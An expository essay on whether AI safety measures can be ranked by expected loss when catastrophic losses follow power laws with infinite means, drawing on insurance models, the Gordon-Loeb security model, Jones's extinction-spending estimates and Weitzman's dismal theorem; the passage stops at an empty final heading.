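# Ranking AI safety investments by expected loss when catastrophic losses may have an infinite mean

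## What expected loss is, and when a loss has an infinite mean

Expected loss is the average of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Insurers use it to set premiums. Public agencies use it to choose between safety measures by dividing the expected loss each measure would remove by its cost, then funding the measures with the highest ratios. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly ranks priorities chosen by more than 20 experts, comparing each one's importance with the effort it requires and the attention it already receives. The economist Charles Jones comes closer to calculating expected loss, estimating what containing AI is worth by multiplying a probability by the value of a life (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). If a society values a life at $10 million, it should pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of one death.

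Calculations like these require the loss to have a finite mean, or probability-weighted average. In some mathematical models of catastrophe, the average grows without limit as larger losses are included, so the loss has an infinite mean. If AI losses behave this way, a ranking of safety measures by expected loss usually becomes undefined. It reverses only in certain identifiable cases. Averages of past incidents also become a poor guide to what to fund first.

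### Expected loss

Suppose a system runs for a year with a 90% chance of no loss, a 9% chance of losing $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million. Its expected loss is 0.09 × $1 million + 0.01 × $100 million, or $1.09 million, although no actual year will cost that amount. More than nine tenths of the figure comes from the outcome with a 1% chance. The AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* describes fields where rare, extreme events can dominate the overall expected impact in this way.

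For a single catastrophe E, the same average splits into two factors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilizational risk, gives the relation as

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E],

where L is a loss that is zero unless E happens, P(E) is the probability of E, and E[L | E] is the average loss given that E has happened. The formula comes with a condition, which is that L must have a finite expectation. That is easy to read past, but without it the product is infinite for every positive P(E), however small.

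### Power laws and the tail index

Whether the condition holds depends on how quickly large losses become rare. The useful quantity here is the exceedance probability, the probability that a loss is larger than a stated threshold. For human heights it collapses within a few centimetres of the tallest people on record. For a power law it falls much more slowly, by the same factor each time the threshold rises tenfold:

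P(X > x) ≈ constant × x^(−α).

The exponent α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail, so very large losses are more likely. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) replace the constant with a function L(x), such as a logarithm, and require only that L(tx)/L(x) approach 1 as x grows, for every positive t. This lets a loss follow a power law in its tail without following one exactly everywhere.

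The standard case is the Pareto distribution, which takes its name from the Italian polymath Vilfredo Pareto and first served to describe the distribution of wealth. It has a minimum loss m and no other complications:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α for x above m.

If the minimum loss is 1 unit, about one loss in 31,600 is larger than 1,000 units when α = 1.5, compared with about one in 250 when α = 0.8.

Published values of α follow two conventions. Some fields quote the exponent of the exceedance probability (the tail index), as here, while others quote the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by exactly 1. According to *Pareto models for risk management* (2019), the density exponent is most common in physics and the study of networks, and the tail index in economics. Mistaking a density exponent for a tail index can make an infinite mean look finite. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues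 (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, fitted a power law to cyber incidents that hit more than one organisation and reported α = 1.74. That is a density exponent, so the tail index is 0.74. The fit describes a weighted count of victims, not dollars. Their finding that a tenfold larger incident is about 5.5 times rarer also follows from the tail index, since 10^0.74 is about 5.5.

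### Why the line falls at α = 1

For a loss that cannot be negative, the mean equals the area under the exceedance curve, which plots the probability that the loss exceeds each level. A loss of 5 exceeds every level from 0 up to 5, a range of length 5, so adding up these probabilities over all levels gives the average loss. The area is finite if the mean stays bounded when losses above a value M are counted as M and M grows.

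With a minimum loss of 1, the exceedance probability is 1 up to that minimum and x^(−α) beyond it. The average with losses cut off at M is therefore 1 plus the integral of x^(−α) from 1 to M, which comes to

1 + (M^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)

for any α other than 1, and to 1 + ln M for α = 1. Everything turns on M^(1−α). If α is above 1, the exponent is negative, the term shrinks to nothing as M grows, and the average settles at α/(α − 1). If α is below 1, the exponent is positive and the average grows without limit. At α = 1 the logarithm also grows without limit, only more slowly.

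| Cut-off M | Average for α = 1.5 | Average for α = 1 | Average for α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 2.94 | 7.9 | 15.9 |
| 10^6 | 2.998 | 14.8 | 75.2 |
| 10^9 | 2.9999 | 21.7 | 311.5 |
| none | 3 | infinite | infinite |

For α = 1.5, counting every loss above 1,000 as exactly 1,000 would miss about 2% of the mean. For α = 0.8, raising the cut-off from a million to a billion more than quadruples the average, and raising it to a trillion roughly quadruples it again. The difference depends on how quickly the probability of exceeding a given loss falls as the loss grows. At α = 0.8, that probability falls by a factor of 6.3 when the loss goes up tenfold, so each tenfold band of loss adds about 1.6 times as much to the average as the band before it. At α = 1.5, it falls by a factor of 32, and each band adds only about a third as much as the last. At α = 1, every band adds the same amount,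 about 2.3, however large the losses get.

The boundary between finite and infinite means is sharp in the theorems but much less clear in practice. A Pareto loss with α = 1.01 has a mean of 101 times the minimum loss, while one with α = 1 has an infinite mean. If each loss is capped at a billion times the minimum, the means are 19.7 and 21.7 times the minimum. Nobody could distinguish the two distributions using a realistic record of losses.

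### A property of a model

A loss distribution can have an infinite mean even though every possible loss is finite. Under the Pareto distribution with α = 0.8, half of all losses are below 2.4 times the minimum, and one in a hundred is above 316 times the minimum. These figures are quantiles, which are finite for every α. A quantile is the loss that a stated fraction of cases exceed, and it can also be defined over time, as with the one-in-a-hundred-years loss.

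Any record of past losses is finite, so its sample average, the total recorded loss divided by the number of recorded events, is finite too. An infinite mean is therefore a property of a model that someone fits to the record, not of the record itself. It still affects how the sample average behaves as events accumulate. If the events are independent draws from one distribution, the sample average settles on the mean when the mean is finite, by the law of large numbers, and eventually grows past any limit when the mean is infinite. Chen and Wang cite the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot for the point that a finite sample average is therefore no argument against a model with an infinite mean.

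A simple calculation can produce a variable with an infinite mean. If we draw a number at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and divide 1 by it, the result exceeds x with probability 1/x for any x ≥ 1. This makes it a Pareto variable with α = 1.

One objection to infinite-mean models is that the world contains only so much money and so many people. Chen and Wang accept this, but defend the models because they fit many datasets better than the alternatives and show features of risk that finite-mean models hide. Imposing a loss ceiling, the largest loss that is physically or economically possible, always restores a finite mean, but the expected loss then depends on the ceiling, as the column for α = 0.8 shows. Data cannot prove that a mean is infinite. In *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) found that such models gave the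 better overall fit in their examples, but added that one can never be sure such a model produced any real dataset.

### Two measures at the same price

Safety measures can act on two different parts of a loss. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow a model from insurance to separate them. Over a period t, a random number N(t) of harmful events occurs, event i causes a loss Z_i, and the total is

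X(t) = Z_1 + Z_2 + … + Z_N(t).

If the sizes of events are independent of how many occur, the expected total loss is the expected number of events multiplied by their mean size, provided that this mean is finite. When Carpenter and colleagues extend the model to AI catastrophes, they require the distribution of sizes to have a finite mean but otherwise leave it almost entirely open.

A frequency measure makes harmful events rarer without changing their size. Screening out malicious customers before they get access to a model would be roughly this type. A severity measure makes each event smaller without changing how many occur. Limiting how many systems a single AI agent can reach might do this. Many real measures do some of both, but the pure cases are easier to reason about.

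Now take two measures that cost the same:

- Measure A prevents 40% of harmful events. It has the same chance of stopping a large event as a small one, and the events that it misses are as bad as before.
- Measure B prevents nothing, but halves the loss from every event.

If the mean is finite, B ranks higher because it reduces expected loss by 50%, while the other measure reduces it by 40%. Neither measure changes the tail index. Removing events at random reduces the frequency of losses of every size by the same proportion, and halving every loss changes the scale of losses but not the rate at which larger ones become rarer. So if the loss from one event has an infinite mean, it still has one after either measure.

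The residual loss is what remains with a measure in place. The saved loss is the loss without the measure minus the loss with it, in the same course of events. Suppose three events in a year would cause losses of 2, 5 and 100 without any measure, for a total of 107. Under B, the residual loss and the saved loss are both 53.5. Under A, they depend on which events it stops. Stopping only the event of size 5 gives a saved loss of 5 and a residual loss of 102, while stopping only the event of size 100 gives a saved loss of 100 and a residual loss of 7. Saved loss can therefore vary greatly between years that would have had the same losses without the measure. It has its own distribution, whose mean may or may not be finite.

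Both measures are better than doing nothing, and showing this doesn't require an average. Neither measure increases the total loss in any scenario, so with A or B in place the year's loss is no more likely to exceed any threshold, and is less likely to exceed some. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance, and it holds for any tail index. The dispute is about which measure to choose when there is money for only one.

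### What divides the answers

One view is that we cannot use expected loss to choose between A and B once the mean is infinite, because the expected residual loss is infinite under both. A stronger view is that infinite means reverse some rankings. Its supporters can cite the results that Chen and Wang collect on diversification, where spreading exposure over several independent risks goes from prudent to harmful. Others reply to both views that every real loss has a ceiling, so the mean is finite and the ranking still holds. Another option is to rank measures without the mean, using something that exists for any loss, such as an exceedance probability, a quantile or stochastic dominance.

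How much the disagreement matters for AI depends partly on how heavy the tail of AI losses is, and in particular whether α is 1 or less. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see the worst losses per incident rising, and warn that rare, severe events could come to dominate expected loss. Losses with a tail that heavy could still have a finite mean.

The other question is whether averages from past AI incidents can justify any order of priority. The tail is one difficulty, and another is that many records do not measure loss. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that scores the severity of each incident, and treats the scores as ordinal. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so an average of these scores does not estimate expected loss.

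## The case for ranking safety measures by expected loss

Suppose a government has a fixed safety budget and a list of proposals, such as screening the customers of AI companies, hardening hospital networks and stockpiling vaccines. The hazards have little in common, and officials who know one well rarely know the others. Ranking by expected loss puts all the proposals on one list, ordered by how much expected loss each removes per dollar. A measure that removes a yearly 1-in-10 chance of losing $50 million is worth $5 million a year. One that removes a yearly 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100 billion is worth $10 million a year, so it ranks higher if the two cost the same.

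Reductions in expected loss can be added across departments and years. Over enough independent decisions, an agency that consistently chooses the larger expected reduction will also almost certainly lose less than one that does not. Each claim rests on a theorem that holds only under a condition on the mean.

### Savings that add and subtract

The basic result is the linearity of expectation. For any two losses X and Y with finite means,

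E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y] and E[X − Y] = E[X] − E[Y].

An agency can add the expected loss from cyberattacks to the expected loss from power cuts even if the losses are not independent, so it does not need to know how often one causes the other. It can also calculate how much loss a measure is expected to prevent by subtracting the expected loss with the measure from the expected loss without it.

Infinite expected losses can be added, giving an infinite total, but one cannot be subtracted from another, because infinity minus infinity has no defined value. Even addition can fail when variables can be negative as well as positive. Chen and Wang give the example of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. If three variables share a finite mean and always add up to the same constant, that constant must be three times the mean. Three standard Cauchy variables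 can also be related in a way that makes them always add up to the same constant, but that constant can be anything from −0.66 to 0.66, depending on the relationship, so their individual distributions do not determine the total.

Linearity also explains why the expected total loss is the expected number of events multiplied by their mean size. This rule is Wald's identity, after the statistician Abraham Wald. For N events with losses Z_1 to Z_N,

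E[Z_1 + … + Z_N] = E[N] × E[Z].

If exactly n events occur, the expected total loss is n × E[Z] by linearity of expectation. Averaging over the possible values of n gives the expected number of events times E[Z]. This version needs a finite expected number of events, as well as a finite mean loss per event and independence between the number of events and their sizes.

Expected loss can be calculated even when events come in clusters. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) assume that each cyberattack temporarily makes others more likely. With the values in their illustration, this raises the long-run average rate from 27 attacks per unit of time to 67.5. The expected total loss is still the expected number of attacks multiplied by the chance of a breach and the mean loss per breach. This calculation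 assumes that the number of attacks is independent of their size, which they concede is doubtful because both can rise during a wave of attacks.

For the two measures at the same price, Wald's identity does nearly all the work. Measure A, which prevents 40% of harmful events, reduces E[N]. Measure B, which halves the loss from every event, reduces E[Z]. With five events a year and a mean loss of $2 million per event, the figures are:

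| | Events per year | Mean loss per event | Expected yearly loss | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 5 | $2 million | $10 million | – |
| A | 3 | $2 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| B | 5 | $1 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Both | 3 | $1 million | $3 million | $7 million |

Together the measures save $7 million, less than the $9 million sum of their separate savings, because the second can only reduce the loss that remains after the first. Adding B to A saves another $3 million, and adding A to B saves another $2 million.

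The $2 million does not affect the ranking, because A leaves 60% of the expected loss and B leaves 50% for any finite mean. With Pareto losses and a minimum of $1 million, a tail index of 1.5 gives a mean of $3 million, so at five events a year A saves $6 million and B saves $7.5 million. A tail index of 1.01 gives a mean of $101 million, and the savings rise to $202 million and $252.5 million. B saves 25% more than A in both cases, so it would still save more per dollar if it cost less than 25% more than A. An agency can therefore rank the two measures without knowing the mean, provided the mean is finite.

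I would be easy to overstate this advantage, though.

It holds because both measures act on the same hazard. To compare a measure against cyberattacks with one against engineered pandemics, the agency needs an estimate of the mean loss from each hazard.

### Many decisions and many risks

The usual argument for letting expected loss guide decisions, even though nobody experiences an expected loss, is the law of large numbers. The average of many independent losses settles on their mean, provided that the mean is finite. Suppose a thousand unconnected sites each face the losses in the table. Their average yearly loss will be close to $6 million per site if they all install A and close to $5 million if they all install B. The law also justifies estimating a mean from records or simulated outcomes.

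The law of large numbers does not specify how quickly the average settles, and when the tail index is only just above 1, this can take an extremely long time. The law also assumes that the series of decisions continues. Human extinction would end the series, so an appeal to the long run gives no reason to weigh that loss by its expected value.

Another objection is that expected loss ignores risk aversion. A risk-averse person would rather lose $50 million for certain than take a coin toss between losing $100 million and losing nothing, though the two have the same expected loss. Part of the reply comes from a 1967 result by the economist Paul Samuelson, which Chen and Wang summarise. If risks are independent, identically distributed and have a finite mean, a risk-averse person does best by spreading a fixed exposure equally over them. With two independent risks, each equally likely to cost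 $100 million or nothing, someone who bears the whole of one has a 50% chance of losing $100 million. Someone who bears half of each has a 25% chance of losing that much, and the expected loss is $50 million either way. As a government pools more such risks, the loss per risk varies less and the mean becomes the main thing left to reduce.

The finite mean is essential here because spreading some infinite-mean losses makes matters worse. The losses must also be independent, which is hard to satisfy for AI. If thousands of firms rely on one model, a single flaw can harm all of them at once. Carpenter and colleagues raise a similar concern about damage that cascades from power grids and transport into financial markets.

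Risk aversion strengthens the case for B over A. In a year with events of size 2, 5 and 100, B leaves a loss of exactly 53.5. A coin-toss measure, which stops each event with probability one half, would leave one of eight equally likely totals, from 0 to 107, which also average 53.5. A risk-averse person prefers the certain loss to the gamble, and the same reasoning applies to any list of events. Since A stops only 40% of events, it is worse than the coin-toss measure and therefore worse than B. This argument holds for every degree of risk aversion, provided the average harm, as that person weighs it, is finite.

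### How much to spend on one hazard

Expected loss can also tell an agency when to stop spending. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked this out for a firm protecting a set of information. An attack occurs with probability t, succeeds with probability v and then costs a fixed amount ℓ, so the expected loss is vtℓ. Spending z on security lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

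(v − S(z, v)) × tℓ − z.

The firm should spend until one more dollar reduces expected loss by only one dollar. In this model, security spending reduces how often losses occur but not how large they are.

The model is best known for its ceiling on spending. In one of the two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb study, the probability of success falls exponentially, as v × e^(−kz), where k depends on v. Write W for the expected loss before any spending. After spending z, the expected loss is W × e^(−kz), and the next dollar removes kW × e^(−kz) of it. Setting this equal to 1 gives

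z = ln(kW)/k, so z/W = ln(kW)/(kW).

The function ln(y)/y has a maximum of 1/e, at y = e. The best amount to spend is therefore at most about 37% of the expected loss, however effective the spending is. If kW is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing, because even the first dollar does not pay for itself.

The other family is S(z, v) = v/(az + 1)^b, with b at least 1. The same ceiling applies, but it drops to 25% when b = 1. In that case, with a = 0.00001, tℓ = $400,000 and v = 0.5, the firm expects to lose $200,000 and should spend about $41,400, or 21% of the expected loss.

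In the model, a large expected loss is also not enough to make a hazard a top priority, because priority depends on how much of that loss a dollar can remove. With the exponential family and the same values of a and tℓ, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. In the upper range, the information is so exposed that a dollar of protection reduces the expected loss very little.

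The 37% ceiling depends on how returns diminish and assumes no fixed costs. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), later work extended the ceiling to every function S that is log-convex in spending, meaning each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it. A security system that does little until it is nearly complete breaks this condition. *Investing in Cybersecurity* credits Willemson and Hausken with finding cases in which the ceiling fails.

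Others who borrow the rule may leave out these conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the budget for controlling AI agents, including human review and circuit breakers, not exceed a third of the expected harm from the agents' actions, and treats anything above that as over-insurance. This limit is sound only if controls on agents have the right kind of diminishing returns, which nobody has established. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) borrows only one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, which it uses to describe safety-related costs in a model of competing firms.

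### One catastrophe with a finite price

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to human extinction. A representative person divides income between consumption c and safety spending x. Extinction either happens once, at the end of a period of about ten years, or not at all. The person maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where u(c) is the utility of consumption, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the value of life afterwards and β discounts the future. Strictly speaking, this is expected utility rather than expected loss. But the catastrophe has only one possible size, so the benefit of another dollar is again a fall in probability multiplied by a fixed value. Jones also lets the avoidable part of the risk fall exponentially with spending, as in one of Gordon and Loeb's families.

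In the baseline case the risk is 1%, and half of it is avoidable. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, optimal spending falls to 8.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen parameters. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

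These percentages look too high on Jones's own valuation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. Jones values remaining life at about 120 years of consumption, after allowing for discounting and the ten years that pass, so cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth about 0.4 years. The discrepancy seems to come from measuring the value of life in single years of consumption and the spending in ten-year periods. If this is an error, it affects the recommended amount but not the method. With the same unit for both, the first dollar in the baseline case would buy about 40 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend would be zero. Some spending would be worthwhile if the stakes were three times as large, as they are when Jones counts one future generation.

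In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari questions other parts of the framework, including whether society should treat extinction as no more than the deaths of everyone alive. Lashkari also questions whether a single probability is appropriate under such deep uncertainty, since a cautious planner could instead choose the action that does best under the worst plausible probability. Finally, Lashkari lists catastrophes that leave people alive, such as mass unemployment and an extreme concentration of power. This last point bears most directly on the tail, because if catastrophes vary in size, the analyst needs a distribution of losses rather than a single loss figure.

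### Catastrophes that have not happened

Carpenter and colleagues work with such a distribution. In a procedure they call dark speculation, one group writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters then estimate how often each would occur and how much it would cost. By Wald's identity, the scenario's expected loss is the product of the two estimates. For past catastrophes, the event rate is the number of events, N, divided by the length of the record, T, and the mean severity is the total loss divided by N. Multiplying the two cancels N and leaves the total loss divided by T.

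Carpenter and colleagues define a mitigator as someone who chooses, at a turning point in a scenario, the action with the smallest expected loss. In one scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes five vials of it and contaminates twenty subway cars, in which 5,000 people then ride. The authorities might monitor AI queries and search laboratories, or they might warn passengers. Monitoring and searches are frequency measures, which would mainly make an attack less likely. A warning is a severity measure and would mainly reduce the number of people exposed. Policymakers can use expected loss to compare both on one scale. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes risk neutrality, so a policymaker who especially fears the largest losses might choose differently.

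### Where the finite mean comes from

None of these models derives a finite mean from records of losses, although the papers presenting two of them give reasons for treating the loss as finite. Gordon and Loeb assume a fixed loss below some very large number, because risk neutrality would be unrealistic above it. They therefore exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. This is a sensible boundary for a firm's security budget, but it leaves no basis for applying the 37% ceiling to catastrophic losses from AI.

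Jones defends valuing each life at about $10 million, the figure US agencies apply to safety policy. The total loss is finite because the baseline counts only people now alive and gives each life a finite value. Counting one future generation of equal size triples the stakes but leaves them finite. The argument concerns how to value one outcome and does not address how quickly larger losses become rarer.

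The other two models assume a finite mean. Callegaro and colleagues allow the loss from each breach to vary but require its mean to be finite. They discuss the weakness of their independence assumption at some length but do not defend the finite mean, although Chen and Wang cite studies that put the tail index of cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7.

Carpenter and colleagues explicitly assume that the mean loss from a catastrophe is finite and that the loss has a moment-generating function. This function is the average of e^(sZ) for a loss Z, and it is usually defined to exist only if that average is finite for some positive s. No power law meets this condition, even one with a tail index of 3 and a finite mean, because e^(sZ) grows faster than the probability of large losses shrinks. If losses follow a power law, their variance formulas also require a tail index above 2. The expected-loss calculation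 needs neither a moment-generating function nor a finite variance, since Wald's identity requires only a finite mean.

They do warn against assigning an infinite loss to a single imagined event, because that event could then outweigh every benefit of AI. This is a good reason to assign each event a finite loss, but it does not support assuming that the mean is finite. Under a power law with a tail index of 1 or less, every event has a finite loss and the mean is still infinite.

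## The view that an infinite mean leaves expected loss with no ranking to give

If the loss from one harmful event follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.8 and a minimum of 1 unit, measures A and B each leave an infinite expected residual loss, and the question of which is smaller has no answer. An agency that ranks by expected loss therefore cannot conclude that the measures are tied or that their earlier order has reversed. Two averages are not equal just because both grow without limit, and nothing in the calculation favours A.

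### Why the difference has no value

Suppose a single event would cause a loss X if nobody did anything. Under A, the residual loss is X with probability 0.6 and zero with probability 0.4. Under B, it is X/2 for certain. A's loss minus B's is therefore +X/2 with probability 0.6 and −X/2 with probability 0.4.

The expected value of a quantity that can take either sign is the average of its positive part minus the average of its negative part. If X has a finite mean μ, this comes to 0.3μ − 0.2μ, or 0.1μ in B's favour. If the mean is infinite, both averages are infinite and their difference is undefined.

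For an event of any given size X, A leaves an average loss of 0.6X and B leaves 0.5X, which is a reasonable ground for choosing B. But this comparison averages over whether A stops the event first and over the event's size second. In the opposite order, the average difference (A's loss minus B's) is plus infinity when A misses the event and minus infinity when A stops it, and their weighted sum is undefined. With a finite mean, the order makes no difference.

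Cutting off the largest losses and letting the cut-off rise does not settle the ranking either. If the cut-off is the same for the events that A stops and the events that it misses, B leads by a growing amount as the cut-off rises, but if it is ten times higher for the events that A stops, A does. The unequal cut-off is artificial, and anyone who believes that losses have a ceiling has good reason to use a common one, but that reason has to come from outside the expected value.

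The infinite mean also matters in the long run. When the mean is finite, B almost certainly leaves the smaller total loss over enough independent events. When α is 0.8, the mean is infinite, and B leaves the smaller total in 60% of cases after one event and in about 72% over a very long series. (The second figure comes from the stable distribution, which describes sums of many losses of this kind.) Lengthening the series further doesn't raise that figure, so B remains the better bet but never becomes nearly certain to do better. In the other 28% of cases, a few enormous events dominate the total, and A happens to have stopped enough of them to leave the smaller loss.

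### What the saved loss can still settle

An agency can still compare some measures with doing nothing, even when the expected residual loss is infinite in both cases. If a measure does not increase the loss in any course of events, the loss it saves is never negative. The saving therefore always has an expected value, finite or infinite, because it has no negative part to subtract.

A measure that removes only the first 10 units of each loss, perhaps by paying for the quick recovery of ordinary services, saves an expected 3.9 units per event when α = 0.8. Removing the first 100 units saves an expected 8.6. Both figures are finite, so the agency can divide them by cost in the usual way, although the worst losses remain almost as large as before.

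A hard limit on how many systems one AI agent can reach might cap losses, if nobody could get round it. With a cap at a million units, the expected loss is finite, so the expected saving is infinite.

| Measure (α = 0.8, minimum loss 1) | Expected residual loss per event | Expected saved loss per event |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 0 |
| Removes the first 10 units | infinite | 3.9 |
| Removes the first 100 units | infinite | 8.6 |
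| A: prevents 40% of events | infinite | infinite |
| B: halves every loss | infinite | infinite |
| Caps each loss at a billion | 311.5 | infinite |
| Caps each loss at a million | 75.2 | infinite |

Expected loss ranks the tighter cap above the looser one, since it saves an extra 236 units per event. Either cap also beats B. B leaves a smaller loss than the million-unit cap only when the original loss is below two million, and then by at most half a million, so B's expected advantage is finite while the cap's is infinite. Expected loss cannot rank two measures only when each does better than the other by an infinite expected amount. This is true of A and B, and probably of many real measures that compete for the same budget.

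The method's treatment of caps ought to worry anyone who wants to use it. A cap at a billion units comes into play in about one event in 16 million, or once in three million years at five events a year. Yet its expected saving is infinite, so by this method it is worth buying at any price.

Expected loss also fails to distinguish reliable caps from unreliable ones. A cap that works only one time in a billion still has an infinite expected saving. If the cap instead fails only one time in a billion, whatever the size of the event, the expected residual loss is still infinite, as it would be with no cap. The method therefore assigns both caps an infinite expected saving and an infinite expected residual loss, although a sensible method would treat them very differently.

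When tails are this heavy, caps do seem more valuable than other measures, and that seems right as a direction for policy. But if two caps are each worth any price, an agency cannot choose between them by the savings alone. Some critics therefore turn to criteria that need no finite mean, or look for a finer arithmetic of infinities, as *Evaluating the Infinite* does.

### The dismal theorem

The best-known version of this problem comes from climate economics. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derived an unbounded willingness to pay from a power law for losses that arises from ignorance and is not assumed at the start.

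The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption today equals 1, and future consumption, after all climate damage, is an uncertain amount C. Weitzman asks how much present consumption society would give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. Economists call this amount the expected stochastic discount factor.

Let Y be the logarithm of C, so that Y falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The argument assumes that Y has a known average but an unknown scale parameter, s, which measures its spread. In the climate case, s loosely represents how strongly the planet amplifies the effect of greenhouse gases. If society knew s and Y followed a normal distribution, the price would be finite and routine to calculate.

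Society has to estimate s from a finite number of observations, starting from a prior view of which values are plausible. Weitzman argues that this view should not depend on the unit of measurement, so the prior probability must fall as a power of s. Very large values of s are then unlikely but still possible, and a finite number of observations cannot rule them out.

Society predicts Y by averaging over all the values of s that remain possible. In the standard case, this gives a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same as the normal curve near its centre but has tails that follow a power law. More observations make the tails thinner, but no finite number makes them as thin as those of the normal distribution. Intuitively, this is because records contain few extreme events and so provide little evidence about how often such events occur.

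With constant relative risk aversion, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, the extra unit is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and a hundred times as much to someone who has lost 90%. In terms of Y, this value is e^(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls. The probability of very low Y shrinks only as a power law, which is too slow to offset that growth, so the average value of the extra unit is infinite for every positive η.

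Weitzman sets a lower bound on consumption that depends on a parameter λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption against the risk of its own destruction. λ resembles the value of a statistical life, but for a whole civilisation. For any given λ, the amount of present consumption society would give up for one more certain unit of future consumption is finite. The dismal theorem is that this amount grows without limit as λ rises, however many observations society has.

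The amount society would pay to remove a catastrophic risk depends heavily on λ. With η = 2, Weitzman's utility function gives that payment as a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + pλ) of consumption, where p is the probability of a life-ending catastrophe. For p = 0.5% and λ = 1,000, he calculates a payment of about 83%. The same formula gives 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. Nobody knows λ to within a factor of ten. This is why Weitzman insists that removing the infinity leaves the underlying difficulty in place, since the finite answer then depends on a number that nobody can defend.

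Unlike in the comparison of A and B, the loss itself has a finite mean here, because society cannot lose more than 100% of its consumption. The mean is infinite only for the harm as a risk-averse society weighs it. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, gives an example in which consumption is 1/(1 + T) after a temperature rise of T degrees. T follows a form of Pareto distribution with a tail index of 4/3 and a mean of 3°C. With η = 2, the value of an extra unit of consumption is (1 + T)². Squaring halves the tail index to 2/3, which makes the average of this value infinite. For a thin-tailed distribution with about the same chance of a rise above 4.5°C, the average is 13.

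An agency's expected loss can therefore be finite in dollars but infinite once risk aversion is included. Counting only dollars avoids the problem, but it values a ruined society's last dollar the same as any other dollar.

Pindyck finds the literal conclusion, that society should give up nearly all its output to limit warming, neither useful nor credible. He traces it to the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. A very large but finite value would be reasonable, since zero consumption usually means death. If that value is capped, the expected gain from reducing warming is finite even with a fat tail.

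### How heavy is heavy enough

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover many real cases. His later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), reduces the mathematics to two exponents: η, written as α in the draft, and k, which governs the probability of very low consumption. Near zero, the probability density of consumption c is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a heavier tail of disasters.

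Multiplying this density by the utility of c gives a quantity proportional to c^(k+1−η), and multiplying it by the value of an extra unit gives c^(k−η). Adding these up towards c = 0 produces two conditions:

- Expected utility is finite only if k + 2 − η > 0.
- The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite only if k + 1 − η > 0.

In tail-index terms, 1/c has α = k + 1, so the conditions become α > η − 1 and α > η.

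Nordhaus works through two cases. With η = 2.5 and k = 1.5, expected utility is finite. He says the expected value of an extra unit is also finite, but by his own condition it is infinite, because k + 1 − η is exactly zero. The quantity to add up is then proportional to 1/c, so its total grows without limit, though only logarithmically. With η = 3.5 and k = 1, both expectations are infinite.

The slip does not affect the main point, which is that the tail has to be fat enough relative to society's aversion to risk. This point does not refute the dismal theorem, because Nordhaus applies the power law to the level of consumption, while Weitzman applies it to the logarithm, where any power law is heavy enough. Nordhaus notes this difference and treats Weitzman's choice as another strong assumption on which the theorem depends.

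He also estimates the tail from economic history, fitting a Pareto distribution to the worst ten-year declines in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The exponent is about 4.2 for all declines above 15% and 2.36 for those above 70%. He concludes that, with an exponent of 3, the expected value of an extra unit would be infinite only if risk aversion were 4 or more, which is higher than economists normally observe.

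This evidence is weaker than it looks. The fitted exponents appear to be tail indices. If so, an exponent of 3 puts the threshold at a risk aversion of 3, not 4, and for the deepest declines the threshold is about 2.4, not far above the 2 that Weitzman uses. The ten-year periods overlap, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. More fundamentally, a collapsing country can still trade with others and receive aid, which a collapsing world could not do. In *Understanding the Improbable*, Conte and Kelly (2021) survey research on fat tails in environmental economics and find that nobody has established whether future consumption has a fat or a thin tail. Almost no data exist on how economies fare after a temperature rise of 7°C or more.

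### Infinite levels and finite choices

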